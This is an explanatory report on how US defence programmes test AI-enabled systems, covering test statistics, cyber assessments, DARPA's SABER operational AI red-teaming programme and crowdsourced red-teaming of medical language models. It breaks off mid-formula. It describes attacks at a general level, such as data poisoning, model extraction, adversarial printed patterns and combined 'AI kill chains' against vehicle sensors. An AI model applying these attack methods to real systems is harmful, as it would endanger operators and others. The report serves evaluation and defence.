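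Testers use measures such as accuracy, precision and recall. Accuracy alone can be misleading when most of the data contains nothing to detect. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 recorded frames contain an obstacle, and the model reports an obstacle in 250 frames and is right in 180 of them. Its recall, the share of real obstacles that it finds, is 180 out of 200, or 90%. Its precision, the share of its reports that are correct, is 180 out of 250, or 72%. Its accuracy, the share of all frames that it labels correctly, is 99.1%, but a model that never reported an obstacle would still be 98% accurate because 9,800 of the frames are empty.

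This stage produces scores for each model, a list of conditions in which it does badly, and a record of where the data came from. Each score applies only to the trained model that was tested. The manual warns that training is partly random, so a second run on the same data may produce a model that behaves differently.

These checks will miss a backdoor unless the test data happen to contain its trigger. They will also miss errors that the training and test data share. If the firm that mislabelled camouflaged soldiers as bushes also labels the government's independent dataset, the model will score well for repeating the error. A programme can reduce that risk by using a different firm to label the government's data.

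### Simulation and hardware in the loop

In simulation, a vehicle's software drives through a virtual landscape using input from virtual cameras and lidar. Testers can simulate a child entering the road a thousand times, or repeat one journey with the sun in a hundred positions. They measure collisions, unnecessary stops, and the distance at which the vehicle detects each obstacle. The results show where failures are most common and help the team choose which conditions to test on a real range.

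A simulation includes only the effects that its designers thought of and could represent, so it may omit, for example, how wet mud scatters a laser pulse. Testers therefore have to validate it by running the same journeys in the simulator and on the range and comparing the outcomes. If the simulated vehicle detects a rock through dust at 25 metres and the real one detects it at 15, thousands of successful simulated runs in dust are very weak evidence that the real vehicle will perform well there.

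Validation is expensive, and programmes sometimes skimp on it. In fiscal 2025, DOT&E disapproved one test plan and one master plan because the programmes had too few resources to validate their simulations. The Navy developed a laboratory to help test new software for its E-2D radar aircraft. It had not accredited the laboratory for operational testing, even though DOT&E had recommended doing so in its two previous annual reports.

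Hardware-in-the-loop testing replaces part of the simulation with real equipment. Engineers feed simulated sensor signals to the computer that will go into the vehicle and measure how quickly and correctly it responds. Suppose the obstacle model takes 80 milliseconds per frame on a developer's workstation but 300 on the vehicle's smaller computer. At 10 metres per second, the vehicle would travel another 2.2 metres before reacting. The manual also tells evaluators to consider the effects of compressing or converting a model to fit such a computer.

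The test records timings and faults in the real computer and its software. But it usually doesn't include the real sensors, so it can't reveal a scratched lens, a loose mounting or a lidar that fails when it vibrates.

### Integrating the vehicle and trying it on a range

During integration testing, the team puts the real sensors, computer, brakes, radio and operator's station together. The manual requires testers to evaluate how the model interacts with the other components, its human operators and the whole system. They might disconnect the lidar, feed the planner a wrong position, or delay the radio link, then record whether the vehicle stops safely and how long the operator takes to notice. The tests produce a list of integration faults and, once engineers have fixed the worst, a configuration ready for the range. Staging a few faults in a yard reveals little about how the vehicle will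 perform over months of use on rough ground.

In the developmental field trial, engineers test that configuration outdoors. They vary speed, light, terrain and obstacles, and compare the results with the specification. They might find that the vehicle stops for a rock at 10 metres per second but not at 14. After the trial, they should be able to judge whether the design meets its requirements and is ready for soldiers to test. The trial can easily miss problems that appear only when the engineers are absent, because engineers know which menus to avoid and tend to restart a frozen computer without much thought.

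When programs skip this work, they find faults at a later and more expensive stage. DOT&E reports that the Navy did little developmental testing of representative hardware for a new infrared search pod on its F/A-18 fighters. Many faults then appeared in integrated and operational testing, and crews had to restart the pod repeatedly. Software updates raised the average time between failures from 4 hours to 12, still short of the required 40.

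In the operational test, soldiers from an ordinary unit run supply missions with vehicles that represent the production model. Testers measure whether the ammunition arrives, how often the vehicles break down, and how hard the operators have to work. The manual also lists questions that matter particularly for AI, such as whether users can predict what the system will do and recognise unexpected behaviour in time to react. The results help show whether the unit can do its job with the vehicle.

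Operational testing is the most realistic of these stages, but it usually has the fewest trials, so a rare failure may never occur. Safety rules also limit what testers can do near people, and the opposing force may lack the enemy's newest jammer. The software may also change during testing. While one F/A-18 software build was in operational testing, the Navy released three further versions to correct problems that the tests had uncovered. Retraining a learned model between tests creates the same difficulty, so the manual requires test plans to state when, how and how often training takes place. Monitoring after deployment has to deal with later changes.

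### Two cyber tests, and how far they reach

The Defense Department's operational guidebook of February 2025 describes two cyber tests. In a cooperative vulnerability and penetration assessment, testers work with the system's owners and can study its design, scan its software and networks, and try to exploit what they find. This is the better test for finding many weaknesses quickly. In an adversarial assessment, a red team acts as an enemy would and tries to disrupt the mission while a unit operates and defends the system. This test is better for learning whether an attack would stop the unit from completing its mission.

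Both tests were still standard at the end of 2025. The *Cyber Handbook* (2025) from OPTEVFOR, the Navy's operational test command, includes both, and the Navy planned to run them on the E-2D's new software in the last quarter of that year.

A cooperative team testing the supply vehicle might find that the maintenance port accepts a default password and lets anyone replace the obstacle model. An adversarial team might use the same port to disable the convoy. Both teams would have reached the model's file, but they could finish testing without learning much about how the model behaves. They could miss that a printed board fools the camera, because that attack doesn't involve a network.

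Manual 5000.101 partly fills this gap. It requires live-fire testing to include "counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion, and extraction", and to consider attacks on the data, the model and the sensors. This is the clearest binding requirement that testers attack the model itself. But the manual doesn't specify how many attacks testers must try, how much the attackers should know, or what success rate is acceptable. It leaves the procedures to companion documents, including the Department of Defense's *DoDM 5000.99* (2024) on survivability and lethality, and to each programme's test plan.

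The manual's definitions are also loose. Its glossary defines extraction as using AI techniques to retrieve information or features from data, which describes much ordinary data analysis. A test team could read the requirement as covering the theft of a working copy of the model, the recovery of secrets from it, or something else. Two programmes could therefore run quite different tests and both claim to have complied.

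The Army's Autonomous Transport System-Vehicle is a real programme that closely resembles the invented vehicle. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Threat Resource Activity (TETRA)* reports that, for upcoming trials, a Defense Department centre has identified a way to imitate an enemy who uses lasers to degrade the vehicle's lidar. Such a test would cover the sensor, the model and the vehicle's response together, but the account gives no results.

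Guidance on cyber testing in the earlier stages has lagged but is improving. In July 2025 CSIAC (2025), a Defense Department information centre, presented the third version of a guidebook on cyber developmental testing, with a separate online appendix on AI-enabled systems planned for August. The Department of War's *DoW Manual 5000.103, Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026) made procedures for such testing binding from 25 February 2026. Methods for attacking models have been in development since at least fiscal 2023, when DOT&E was working with CDAO, national laboratories and red teams on assessment tools specific to AI.

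### How many clean runs are enough?

Testers often want to claim that a system fails less than some percentage of the time. Suppose the vehicle's true failure rate is $p$ and the runs are independent. The chance that it completes $n$ runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To make the claim with 95% confidence, testers need enough runs that a vehicle with a failure rate of $p$ would pass by luck no more than 5% of the time:

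$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

The testers need 299 clean runs for a failure rate of 1%, and 2,995 for a rate of 0.1%. If each run takes twenty minutes, that is about 100 hours of driving for the 1% rate and 1,000 for the 0.1% rate. Dividing three by the failure rate gives the approximate number of runs needed.

These numbers assume that the vehicle never fails during testing. If it fails once, the testers need 473 runs in total, including the failure, to support the same claim about a 1% failure rate. Requiring 299 runs without a failure would also reject about a quarter of vehicles that fail, on average, only once in 1,000 runs, because each has only about a 74% chance of passing.

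The runs also have to be independent, which is difficult on a range. Ten runs on the same afternoon share the same weather, dust and operator. If testers make $m$ runs a day and $\rho$ is the correlation between outcomes on the same day, the total of $n$ runs is worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With ten runs a day for thirty days and a correlation of 0.2, 300 runs are worth about 107. A clean record would then support a claim of less than about 2.8%, not 1%.

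Even a perfect set of 2,995 independent runs gives no assurance against an enemy who chooses the worst case. The runs estimate an average. Let $w_c$ be the share of runs that take place in situation $c$, and $p_c$ the failure rate in that situation. Testing puts a limit on the first of these quantities, while an enemy who can create any situation gets the second:

$$\bar p = \sum_c w_c\,p_c \qquad\qquad p_{\text{worst}} = \max_c p_c$$

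If a vehicle fails only when it encounters one kind of roadside object, and that object appears in one run in 1,000, there is about a 74% chance that 299 test runs will not include it. The testers would then see no failures and truthfully report 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, even though an enemy could put the object in front of every convoy.

Adding more random runs is a poor way to find rare or deliberately caused failures. Testers would need about three million runs to have a 95% chance of meeting a one-in-a-million object at least once, and none of those runs would include a pattern that an enemy has yet to design. Testers have to search deliberately for the worst case, as an attacker would, and the assurance they can give depends on how well they search. DARPA's SABER programme aims to build teams that can do this on complete systems.

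### Which conditions should the testers choose?

The vehicle's performance may depend on light, weather, dust, track surface, obstacle type and speed. If testers choose four levels of each, such as noon, low sun, dusk and night for light, there are $4^6$, or 4,096, combinations. Running each combination once, at twenty minutes a run, would take more than 1,300 hours. To demonstrate a failure rate below 1% in each combination, testers would need 299 clean runs per combination, or more than 1.2 million in total.

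Pairwise testing is a common way to reduce the number of runs. The testers choose a set of runs in which every level of each condition appears at least once with every level of every other condition. Six conditions with four levels each form 15 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of levels, for a total of 240. Each run covers 15 of these combinations, one for each pair of conditions, so the testers need at least 16 runs. In practice, a few dozen are enough.

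This works well when a fault needs only two conditions, such as low sun and a wet track. It can miss a fault that needs low sun, a wet track and dust together. Six conditions form 20 groups of three, and each group has 64 combinations, for a total of 1,280. Each run covers 20 of these combinations, so 24 runs cover at most 480, or 37.5%. Testing every three-way combination would take at least 64 runs and could still miss faults that need four conditions.

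Pairwise testing can miss other faults too. A fault that causes failure in one run out of five will probably stay hidden if the relevant pair appears only once or twice. Testers will also miss a fault that lies between the chosen levels or depends on a condition they left off the list. For example, if every run lasts twenty minutes, they won't discover that a lens fogs up after three hours.

Manual 5000.101 lists combinatorial testing, the general method that includes pairwise testing, among its examples of advanced techniques, but doesn't prescribe how many factors to test in combination. It also lists fuzz testing, which generates random and unexpected inputs, and differential testing, which compares similar implementations and treats disagreements as signs of a fault. For example, the testers could run two versions of the obstacle model on 10,000 unlabelled frames and have a person examine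 only the frames on which the versions disagree. This takes little human effort, but it misses any mistake that both versions make.

A sensible programme would probably combine these methods. It could use simulation to search thousands of combinations, use pairwise testing to choose the first range runs, and use the remaining range time to repeat the conditions that looked worst. DOT&E likewise recommends the statistical design of experiments to get the most information from scarce test resources.

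### What the operational test director found in fiscal 2025

DOT&E oversaw 173 systems at the end of September 2025. That year it assessed the adequacy of testing in 26 system evaluations and judged it adequate in 16, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. The causes of the shortfalls included fielding systems before operational testing, testing systems that did not represent the fielded version, poor simulations and too little data. DOT&E also recorded that some networks and subsystems were off limits to cyber testers.

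Four of 11 systems were judged operationally effective, or 36%, compared with 53% over the previous nine years. With only 11 systems, the drop could easily be due to chance. Six of 12 systems were survivable, up from 30% earlier, and vulnerability to cyberattack was the main reason others fell short. These figures cover all kinds of weapons, with no separate rate for AI-enabled systems.

Some of the office's work did concern AI directly. One project applied machine learning to aircraft missile-warning systems. In simulated engagements, the new algorithms identified known missiles faster and more accurately than the algorithms already in service, and DOT&E considered them worth developing further. The office's threat intelligence group examined 38 projects on AI-enabled electronic warfare and produced 19 reports, which covered test methods, data analysis and policies for testing such systems.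 The office also completed a report for the Senate Armed Services Committee on testing the survivability of AI systems, but the annual report's summary gives only that report's title and status.

Test ranges are in short supply. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of the same report, calls for permanent test environments where several unmanned systems can operate together safely, with enough radio spectrum and the instruments to record their effect on a mission. It also recommends a credible synthetic range for autonomous systems that can connect real hardware and software to simulated conditions. Such a range would make it much easier for a programme like the supply vehicle to test rare and dangerous combinations of conditions before risking a real vehicle.

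Validated models of enemy weapons are also scarce. DOT&E warns that rival powers are developing weapons faster than the department can build validated, detailed models of them. Recent electronic warfare programmes for ships had only two threat models that the intelligence agencies had validated for operational testing. The office also wants combat simulations to include cyberattacks and jamming, since a system that performs well in a simulation without them may fail when someone interferes with its communications.

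The department also lacks some of the people it needs. According to DOT&E, measuring the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems requires more expertise in software integration and data analysis. Cyber testing needs more red teams and more people who understand how attackers and defenders use machine learning, a somewhat different skill from attacking a model. DOT&E plans to study what expertise the test workforce lacks after recent reductions. It lost nearly 100 civilian posts of its own in 2025. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office found these cuts limit the depth and breadth of DOT&E's oversight.

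## How does an operational AI red team work?

An operational AI red team attacks a complete AI-enabled system during a realistic mission and measures how much the attack harms the mission. DARPA's two-year SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is the main public attempt to build such a team in the United States. It concerns self-driving vehicles and drones, so its methods would suit the supply vehicle much better than the intelligence assistant.

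### The gap DARPA wanted to fill

DARPA started from the premise that nobody had an established way to assess deployed battlefield AI for weaknesses an enemy could exploit. Its solicitation for bids, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), argues that earlier research left out the hard parts of a real attack. Researchers usually controlled both the model and its inputs, so they never had to work out how an enemy would obtain the model or alter the inputs. They also tended to test single images, whereas a vehicle's camera moves and the light changes. DARPA therefore treats the published success rates of attacks as an upper bound for attacks in the field.

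A simple calculation shows how large the gap could be. Let $a$ be the chance that the attackers get the access they need, $d$ the chance that they then deliver the attack, $m$ the chance that the model errs as a result, and $h$ the chance that the error harms the mission:

$$\Pr(\text{mission harmed}) = a \times d \times m \times h$$

Laboratory studies mostly report $m$. If $m$ is 0.9 but the other three are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, the attack harms the mission in about 11% of attempts.

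However, a laboratory result is an upper bound only for the attack the laboratory tried. An enemy who interferes with both a sensor and the scene in front of it may do more damage than one who uses either method alone. Nathaniel Bastian, the programme's manager, told DARPA's news service that researchers had not fully explored how an adversary could combine attacks "to cause real harm on the battlefield".

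In March 2025, Bastian said that operational AI red-teaming did not exist. He was recruiting bidders at the time, so he had a reason to put the point strongly. The operational test director was already working on AI-specific assessment tools in fiscal 2023, though an organised and repeatable practice probably did not yet exist.

### Who does what, and when

SABER has three groups of participants. Contractors develop attack techniques, and one contractor, the integration lead, combines everyone's tools into a shared kit. The blue team, made up of the existing developers of the vehicle and the drone, supplies the systems and supports the trials. A government team, which may include staff from national laboratories and university research centres, plans the exercises, carries out the attacks and judges the results. The contractors and the government team together form the red team.

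The integration lead has a difficult job because specialists in printing, computer intrusion and jamming don't normally design their tools to work together. A pattern calculated on a screen may also lose much of its effect once printed, when sunlight glares off it. DARPA wants the kit to allow for such losses when it generates an attack, and to improve the attack as the team learns more about the target. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a set of slides for prospective bidders, Bastian (2025) hopes eventually to have an AI agent that takes a description of a system and recommends which techniques to use against it.

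The solicitation divides the 24 months into four stages. The participants spend four months preparing, nine attacking the ground vehicle, nine attacking the drone, and two writing up what they learned. Each nine-month exercise contains four experiments of about a week each, in its first, third, sixth and ninth months. The government team uses only existing tools in the first experiment, to set a baseline, and adds the contractors' tools in the other three. DARPA told bidders to budget for four trips to Seattle and four to West Point, New York.

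### The vehicle and the drone

The ground vehicle appears to come from RACER, DARPA's programme on fast off-road driving. A bidder described it as a RACER vehicle with colour cameras and lidar, and DARPA answered without correcting him. According to the solicitation, the vehicle will probably also have thermal cameras, radar and satellite positioning. *Autonomous "Grand Challenge" program from DARPA reaching endpoint* (Daigle, 2026) explains that RACER software can drive without satellite positioning or a prepared map. A forged satellite position might therefore do less harm to this vehicle than to the invented supply vehicle, which uses satellite positioning to plan its route.

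The drone is a rotary-wing aircraft with colour and thermal cameras. Its developers are adding AI so that it can finish a reconnaissance or strike mission after jamming cuts it off from its human operator. The models in both systems are discriminative, meaning they interpret sensor data and don't generate text or images. DARPA excluded generative AI because it expected discriminative models to be widely used in military systems sooner.

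The red team may use almost any means of entry, but the attack has to work through an AI component. For example, the team may alter the model's weights so that the vehicle steers badly, but it may not take over the steering directly. DARPA also excluded cyberattacks on the blue team's command posts. These limits keep SABER from repeating ordinary cyber tests, but they also mean that a commander can't learn from its results whether an enemy would do better to jam the radio than to attack the model.

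### Why the attackers' knowledge varies

According to the solicitation, the organisers will give the red team no passwords or model weights in advance and will not plant backdoors in the sensors. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that the trials will include white-box, grey-box, black-box and "hidden-box" access. The FAQ does not define hidden-box access, but presumably the team cannot even submit inputs to the model and see the outputs. The FAQ seems to conflict with the solicitation, since a white-box attacker has the model's weights by definition. Perhaps the team will receive the weights in some trials and have to steal them in others.

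DARPA says it varies the information the team receives to examine how much access matters. Suppose an attack reduces the vehicle's speed by 60% when the team has the model and by 55% when it has almost no information. Keeping the model secret would then give little protection, and the programme office would need to change the vehicle. If the reductions were 60% and 5%, it would make more sense to guard the model closely and replace it whenever the enemy captured a vehicle.

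Giving the team some information also saves time. A team that spends six days of a seven-day experiment failing to break into a database learns something about the database but almost nothing about the model. An enemy might have a year to break in, and by granting access in some trials, the organisers can find out what such an enemy could do after getting in.

### One assessment cycle

The red team begins by surveying the system, from the data that trained the model to the signals that reach it on the road. Bastian's slides mark eight points where an attacker could interfere:

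- the surroundings, while the developers are collecting training data there
- the sensors themselves
- the link that carries sensor data to storage
- the database of training examples
- the model, during development
- the feed of data to the finished model
- the model's answers, which may reveal how it works or what it learned from
- the scene in front of the finished system, where the attacker can place a trigger or a pattern

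For the supply vehicle, the survey might show that the contractor collects new recordings on the supply route every month, or that the lidar and cameras share a data cable.

The team then chooses techniques by weighing the damage each would likely do against the time and money it would take. An attack that requires two months of access to the training data can't be used against a convoy that leaves tomorrow, but it may seriously threaten the whole fleet. DARPA asked every bidder to explain how its technique would work in the field and to justify the cost.

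Next, the team combines techniques, which DARPA groups as physical, adversarial-AI, cyber and electronic-warfare methods. DARPA calls a sequence of steps that ends in harm to the system an "AI kill chain". For instance, one specialist might break in and copy the obstacle model, a second might use the copy to design a misleading object, and a third might degrade another sensor so that the vehicle relies more on the one the object deceives. The team has to plan such combinations because the systems have several sensors. When a bidder asked whether defeating one sensor would be enough, DARPA replied that the red team must consider effects on more than one.

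The team works at the test site during the experiment, and all participants need a SECRET clearance or higher. The organisers plan to vary how conspicuous the attacks are. They will also test poisoned training data, although they do not guarantee that the blue team will retrain its model on it. That seems realistic, since an enemy who left painted crates along the supply route could not be sure of that either. A human supervises the system, and DARPA intends to assess how the attacks affect his decisions as well as the machine.

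The team can make only a few comparisons in a week. Suppose the drone completes 90% of its missions normally and 60% under attack. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the team would need about 32 flights with the attack and 32 without. Testing five attacks at each of four levels of access would take 640 flights under attack, or more than 90 a day. Bastian plans to choose the trials by statistical design of experiments, which gets more information from each flight, but the team still won't be able to test most combinations.

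After the trials, the government team estimates the harm to the mission and records which tactics worked. Its findings inform the choice of techniques for the next experiment. The red team also shares feedback with the blue team, but DARPA excluded work on improving the blue team's defences from SABER.

### Model errors and mission harm

A red team can measure an attack's effect at several levels. The table gives examples for the supply vehicle and for a reconnaissance drone.

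| Level | Supply vehicle | Reconnaissance drone |
|---|---|---|
| Model error | Misses an obstacle in 40% of frames | Labels a lorry as a building in 40% of frames |
| System behaviour | Brakes late, stops or takes a detour | Turns towards the wrong place |
| Mission harm | Ammunition arrives late or not at all | Staff don't get the information they needed |

Only the last row shows harm to the mission. A large model error may do no harm if the vehicle has already recorded the obstacle, but even a small error at a bridge may be disastrous.

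SABER's main measure for the drone, the share of missions it completes, is close to the last row. Its main measure for the vehicle is average speed, which describes the system's behaviour and is a rougher guide to mission harm. Suppose vehicles carrying ammunition normally cover a 4.8-kilometre track at 8 metres per second. One attack slows every journey to 6 metres per second, so each load takes 13 minutes and 20 seconds to arrive instead of 10 minutes. Another attack stops one vehicle in four at the depot gate and doesn't affect the rest. Average speed across all the vehicles is 6 metres per second in both cases, but in the second a quarter of the ammunition never arrives.

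Average speed could also understate the danger of hiding an obstacle from the vehicle. A vehicle that fails to detect an obstacle does not slow down until it hits it, so average speed may change little even if the obstacle is a soldier. The testers should also record collisions, completed deliveries and interventions by the operator. Bastian lists overall vehicle safety among the things an attack on the vehicle's perception could affect.

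### DARPA's score for the red team

DARPA combines damage, time and cost into one score for the red team's effectiveness, $R$:

$$R = \frac{1}{\theta_P P + \theta_T T + \theta_C C}$$

$P$ is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without an attack. $T$ and $C$ are the time and cost of producing the attack, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The three $\theta$ values are weights that sum to 1 and reflect what matters most in a given operation. A harmful, quick and cheap attack has a low $P$, $T$ and $C$, and so a high $R$. DARPA's targets are increases of 10%, 20% and 40% over the baseline in the second, third and fourth experiments.

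The score can rise without the attacks doing more damage. Suppose performance has a weight of 0.5 and the other two terms have weights of 0.25 each. In the baseline experiment, the attack cuts the vehicle's speed from 8 metres per second to 6, so $P$ is 0.75. If $T$ is 0.6 and $C$ is 0.4, then $R$ is 1.6, and a 40% increase would bring it to 2.24. The team could reach that figure by cutting the speed to about 3.1 metres per second, or with no extra damage by reducing the sum of $T$ and $C$ from 1.0 to about 0.29. Both improvements are useful, since an attack that needs fewer resources is a greater threat, but the total doesn't show the programme office which one the team achieved. The government team should therefore report $P$, $T$ and $C$ separately as well as the total.

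Readers could also misjudge whether a higher number is better or worse. Bastian calls $1/R$ a proxy for operational security risk, but $1/R$ gets smaller as the attacks get better, so a low value would mean a high risk. His slides also pair the drone's success rate without an attack with its failure rate under attack. Dividing the failure rate by the success rate would make $P$ rise as the damage grew. The solicitation avoids this problem by using the same performance measure with and without an attack.

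The design has a larger weakness as a test of DARPA's hypothesis that a red team with the new tools will assess systems more effectively than a team without them. It compares the first experiment with later ones, but by the ninth month the team will have practiced for months against the same vehicle. Bastian's slides also describe increasingly difficult operating environments for the ground trials. A 40% improvement could therefore come from the tools, the practice or the terrain. DARPA could separate these effects by having the team use only the old tools on some randomly chosen runs in every experiment.

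### Contracts and results so far

DARPA expected to start in early November 2025, but the first known contracts began on 1 February 2026. HigherGov's *HR001126CE029* (2026) lists a contract with Lockheed Martin worth up to $4,699,075, running until 31 January 2028. SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) reproduces a notice awarding $3,888,370 to BAE Systems. In May, Kitware (2026), a software research company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attack techniques and take part in field tests. The three total about $12.6 million. These announcements do not identify the integration lead, and there may be other contracts.

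The BAE notice gives "significant research uncertainties" as the reason for paying the company's costs rather than a fixed price. This is weak evidence for DARPA's claim that the field is new, because DARPA has blanket approval to use this type of contract for all its research.

If the 24 months began in February 2026, the ground-vehicle exercise should run from June 2026 to February 2027, with three of its four experiments done by the end of November 2026. The drone exercise would follow from March to November 2027. As of early December 2026, no public source confirmed that any experiment had taken place, and no results were public.

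Outsiders therefore don't know whether attacks that work in laboratories also work on a moving military vehicle, whether combined attacks do more harm than single ones, or how much an enemy would gain by stealing the model. The programme's secrecy rules could keep both good and bad results from the public, so the lack of published results isn't evidence that the vehicles are secure.

The vehicles are also getting closer to use. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* describes a trial at Fort Knox, Kentucky, in which four RACER vehicles scouted, found simulated enemies and fired a simulated rocket after a human approved it. The testers considered the vehicles ready for other missions too, including delivering food and ammunition, and planned further trials with serving soldiers. The trial demonstrated the vehicles' capabilities, but nobody reported that a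 red team had tried to deceive them. SABER's last scheduled experiment on the ground vehicle is two months away.

### Cyber red teams and the services

SABER borrows from the Defense Department's well-established process for cyber testing, which Bastian's slides show as six phases. In the first four, testers learn the security requirements, map the ways an attacker could get in, look for weaknesses with the developers' cooperation, and attack the system during development. The last two are the cooperative and adversarial assessments that form part of operational testing. For AI security, Bastian found only rough versions of the first three phases, in which people thought about requirements and attacks in the abstract and looked for weaknesses in isolation. SABER is meant to supply the other three.

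A cyber team might use the supply vehicle's maintenance port to disable the convoy. An AI red team could use the same port to copy the obstacle model, design an object that deceives it, and place that object in front of vehicles the team had never touched. This requires intrusion skills and people who understand models, sensors and printing. In an interview for SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian said that earlier work had concentrated too much on the model and neglected the whole chain of development and use.

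Cyber teams were also ahead of AI red teams in organisation. According to Bastian, as of March 2025 no defence organisation had proper guidelines for certifying, accrediting and employing AI red teams, and the department had no test ground for combining physical, digital and cyber attacks.

The Army has the clearest public connection to SABER of any service. Bastian, an Army officer, told SIGNAL Media that the Army needs thorough red-teaming before it can put uncrewed vehicles into formations with soldiers. DARPA also named the Army's simulation and training office as an intended recipient of the results, in particular the branch that manages imitation threats for tests. Bastian mentioned wide interest in the other services and the intelligence agencies. The public SABER documents don't describe any AI red team that a service already operates, but such teams may exist, since a service might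 well not disclose one.

### Can the model spread beyond DARPA?

Few people can do all this work, and the requirement to be on site with a clearance rules out many who can. DARPA addresses this by assembling one team of specialists, so that no contractor has to master everything, and putting their methods into a kit that others can use. HigherGov records 51 bids, which suggests that many organisations were interested, but not that they all had the necessary skills. The kit should help less experienced teams repeat known attacks. It will help less when a new vehicle has a weakness nobody has seen before, and the department may have only one expert who could find it.

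Results from one vehicle may not apply to another. Bastian chose a vehicle and a drone that differ in viewpoint, lighting, sensors, movement and the directions from which an attacker can approach, and he argues that tactics that work on both should also work on new systems. DARPA also told bidders that it wanted attacks that work against a variety of systems. Developers can install the RACER software on any vehicle with suitable sensors, so a weakness in it could affect many vehicles. But two systems are a small sample, and neither resembles a sonar or a missile seeker. If an attack slows the vehicle but does not affect the drone, the team will not know which of the five differences was responsible.

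Secrecy limits who can learn from the findings. Some of the work is classified, and contractors need DARPA's approval before they publish anything. These restrictions are reasonable because a detailed account of how to stop an Army vehicle would help an enemy. DARPA plans to share tactics and lessons with other parts of government and to give the blue team feedback. It also kept techniques classified above SECRET out of the programme, which should make the results easier to share within the department. But independent researchers will have trouble checking the results, and a company that lacks the right clearances may repeat the same mistake when it builds a similar vehicle.

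It is also unclear who will run the red team after the contracts end in January 2028. DARPA's intended recipients include the operational test director's office, US Cyber Command and the Army's simulation office. Bastian told SIGNAL Media that the programme was already working with all three and with the National Security Agency, but none of them has publicly committed money or staff to continue the work. SABER's place within DARPA is also uncertain. Kitware said in May 2026 that its contract came through the Information Innovation Office, which launched the programme, but in July DARPA's website did not list that office among its six technical offices.

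## How are commercial language models assessed for military use?

Because the Defense Department's manual on operational testing and DARPA's SABER programme both exclude generative AI, programme offices have relied on advice, self-assessment and a few experiments to evaluate language models. CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024) announced a set of assessments and tools for the leaders of generative AI projects. Tradewinds, the department's platform for buying AI quickly, offers a broader toolkit that it calls a "self-evaluation resource". A team that fills in such a toolkit honestly may well find gaps in its plans, but the assessment is not independent.

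### What changes with a general-purpose model

The vehicle's obstacle model has one task, and testers can write down the right answer for every frame. A commercial language model has no fixed task, so an officer might use the same model to summarise reports, draft a supply plan and write a computer program. A good score on one of these tasks is weak evidence of how well the model will do the others.

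The company that built the model may not share its training data, so testers can't look for planted text or find out whether the model has already seen their test questions. The company may also keep the weights on its own computers, so testers can only send questions and read the answers, and can't run white-box attacks, which require access to the model's internals. Some companies publish their weights. *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, argues that these models may be easier to test rigorously because testers can inspect more of them, but may also be more exposed to poisoned data and to tampering by later users.

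A language model's behaviour also depends on its instructions, the tools it can use and the documents its search software retrieves. If a developer changes the model's standing instruction from "summarise" to "summarise in three sentences", the model may start to drop caveats. A test result therefore applies only to one combination of model, instructions, tools and documents. A department that used each of three models in ten applications, and received a new version of each model every month, would have 360 combinations to test in a year.

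A new version of a language model can score higher overall but fail on questions that the old version answered correctly. Suppose the old version answers 900 of 1,000 test questions correctly and the new one answers 905. The new version may have corrected 50 old errors and introduced 45 new ones. Officers who had learned where the old version was reliable would not expect those 45 errors, so testers should compare the two versions question by question.

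In his slides, *Operationalizing AI Assurance*, Matthew Johnson (2025), the department's chief of responsible AI, said this work is hard because the technology changes quickly, skilled staff are scarce, and the methods for testing a model's alignment (whether it does what its users intend) are immature. He proposed recruiting crowds of testers, automating the tests and drawing on several disciplines. CDAO had already tried crowdsourced testing.

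### The military medicine pilot

In autumn 2024, CDAO asked doctors and health analysts to look for faults in three popular language models. Humane Intelligence, a technology non-profit, ran the exercise, which covered two possible uses of the models, summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice through a chatbot. CDAO announced the results in January 2025. According to the Defense Health Agency's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025), more than 200 people took part and produced over 800 findings of potential biases and vulnerabilities.

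The participants were volunteers from the military health system. They tested the models on realistic but invented cases, such as a patient record to summarise or a request for clinical advice, and used no real patient data. The organisers hid the models' names to prevent bias. A department spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the findings included demographic bias, but would reveal little else (*Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare*, 2025).

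No public account explains how the organisers counted findings. It is unclear whether two doctors who noticed the same wrong dose produced one finding or two, or whether a reviewer had to confirm a participant's report before it counted. The public also doesn't know how serious the findings were or how they divided among the three models. The department's announcement, reprinted in OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*, calls them "potential" vulnerabilities and biases. CDO Magazine's *DoD Red-Teaming Pilot Identifies 800 AI Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) omits the word "potential".

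The count also comes without the total number of conversations, so it can't be converted into a failure rate. Participants averaged about four findings each. Assuming no conversation produced more than one finding, the models failed in 20% of conversations if each participant held 20, and in 2% if each held 200. Civilian researchers have reported rates for similar work. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, a review of the research, describes a red-team exercise in which Chang and colleagues judged 20.1% of ChatGPT's medical answers inappropriate. Just over half of those, or about 10% of all answers, contained fabricated content. Even these rates don't predict what a doctor would see in ordinary use, because the testers were trying to cause failures.

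The count shows that people who know medicine can find many apparent faults in a short exercise. A doctor will notice a plausible but dangerous dose that an AI engineer would probably overlook. The count does not show which model was safest, how often a patient would be harmed, or how many faults the participants missed.

The organisers could have estimated the last of these if they had kept track of duplicates. Suppose one group of doctors finds $n_1$ distinct faults, a second group working separately finds $n_2$, and $m$ faults appear on both lists. A rough estimate of the total is

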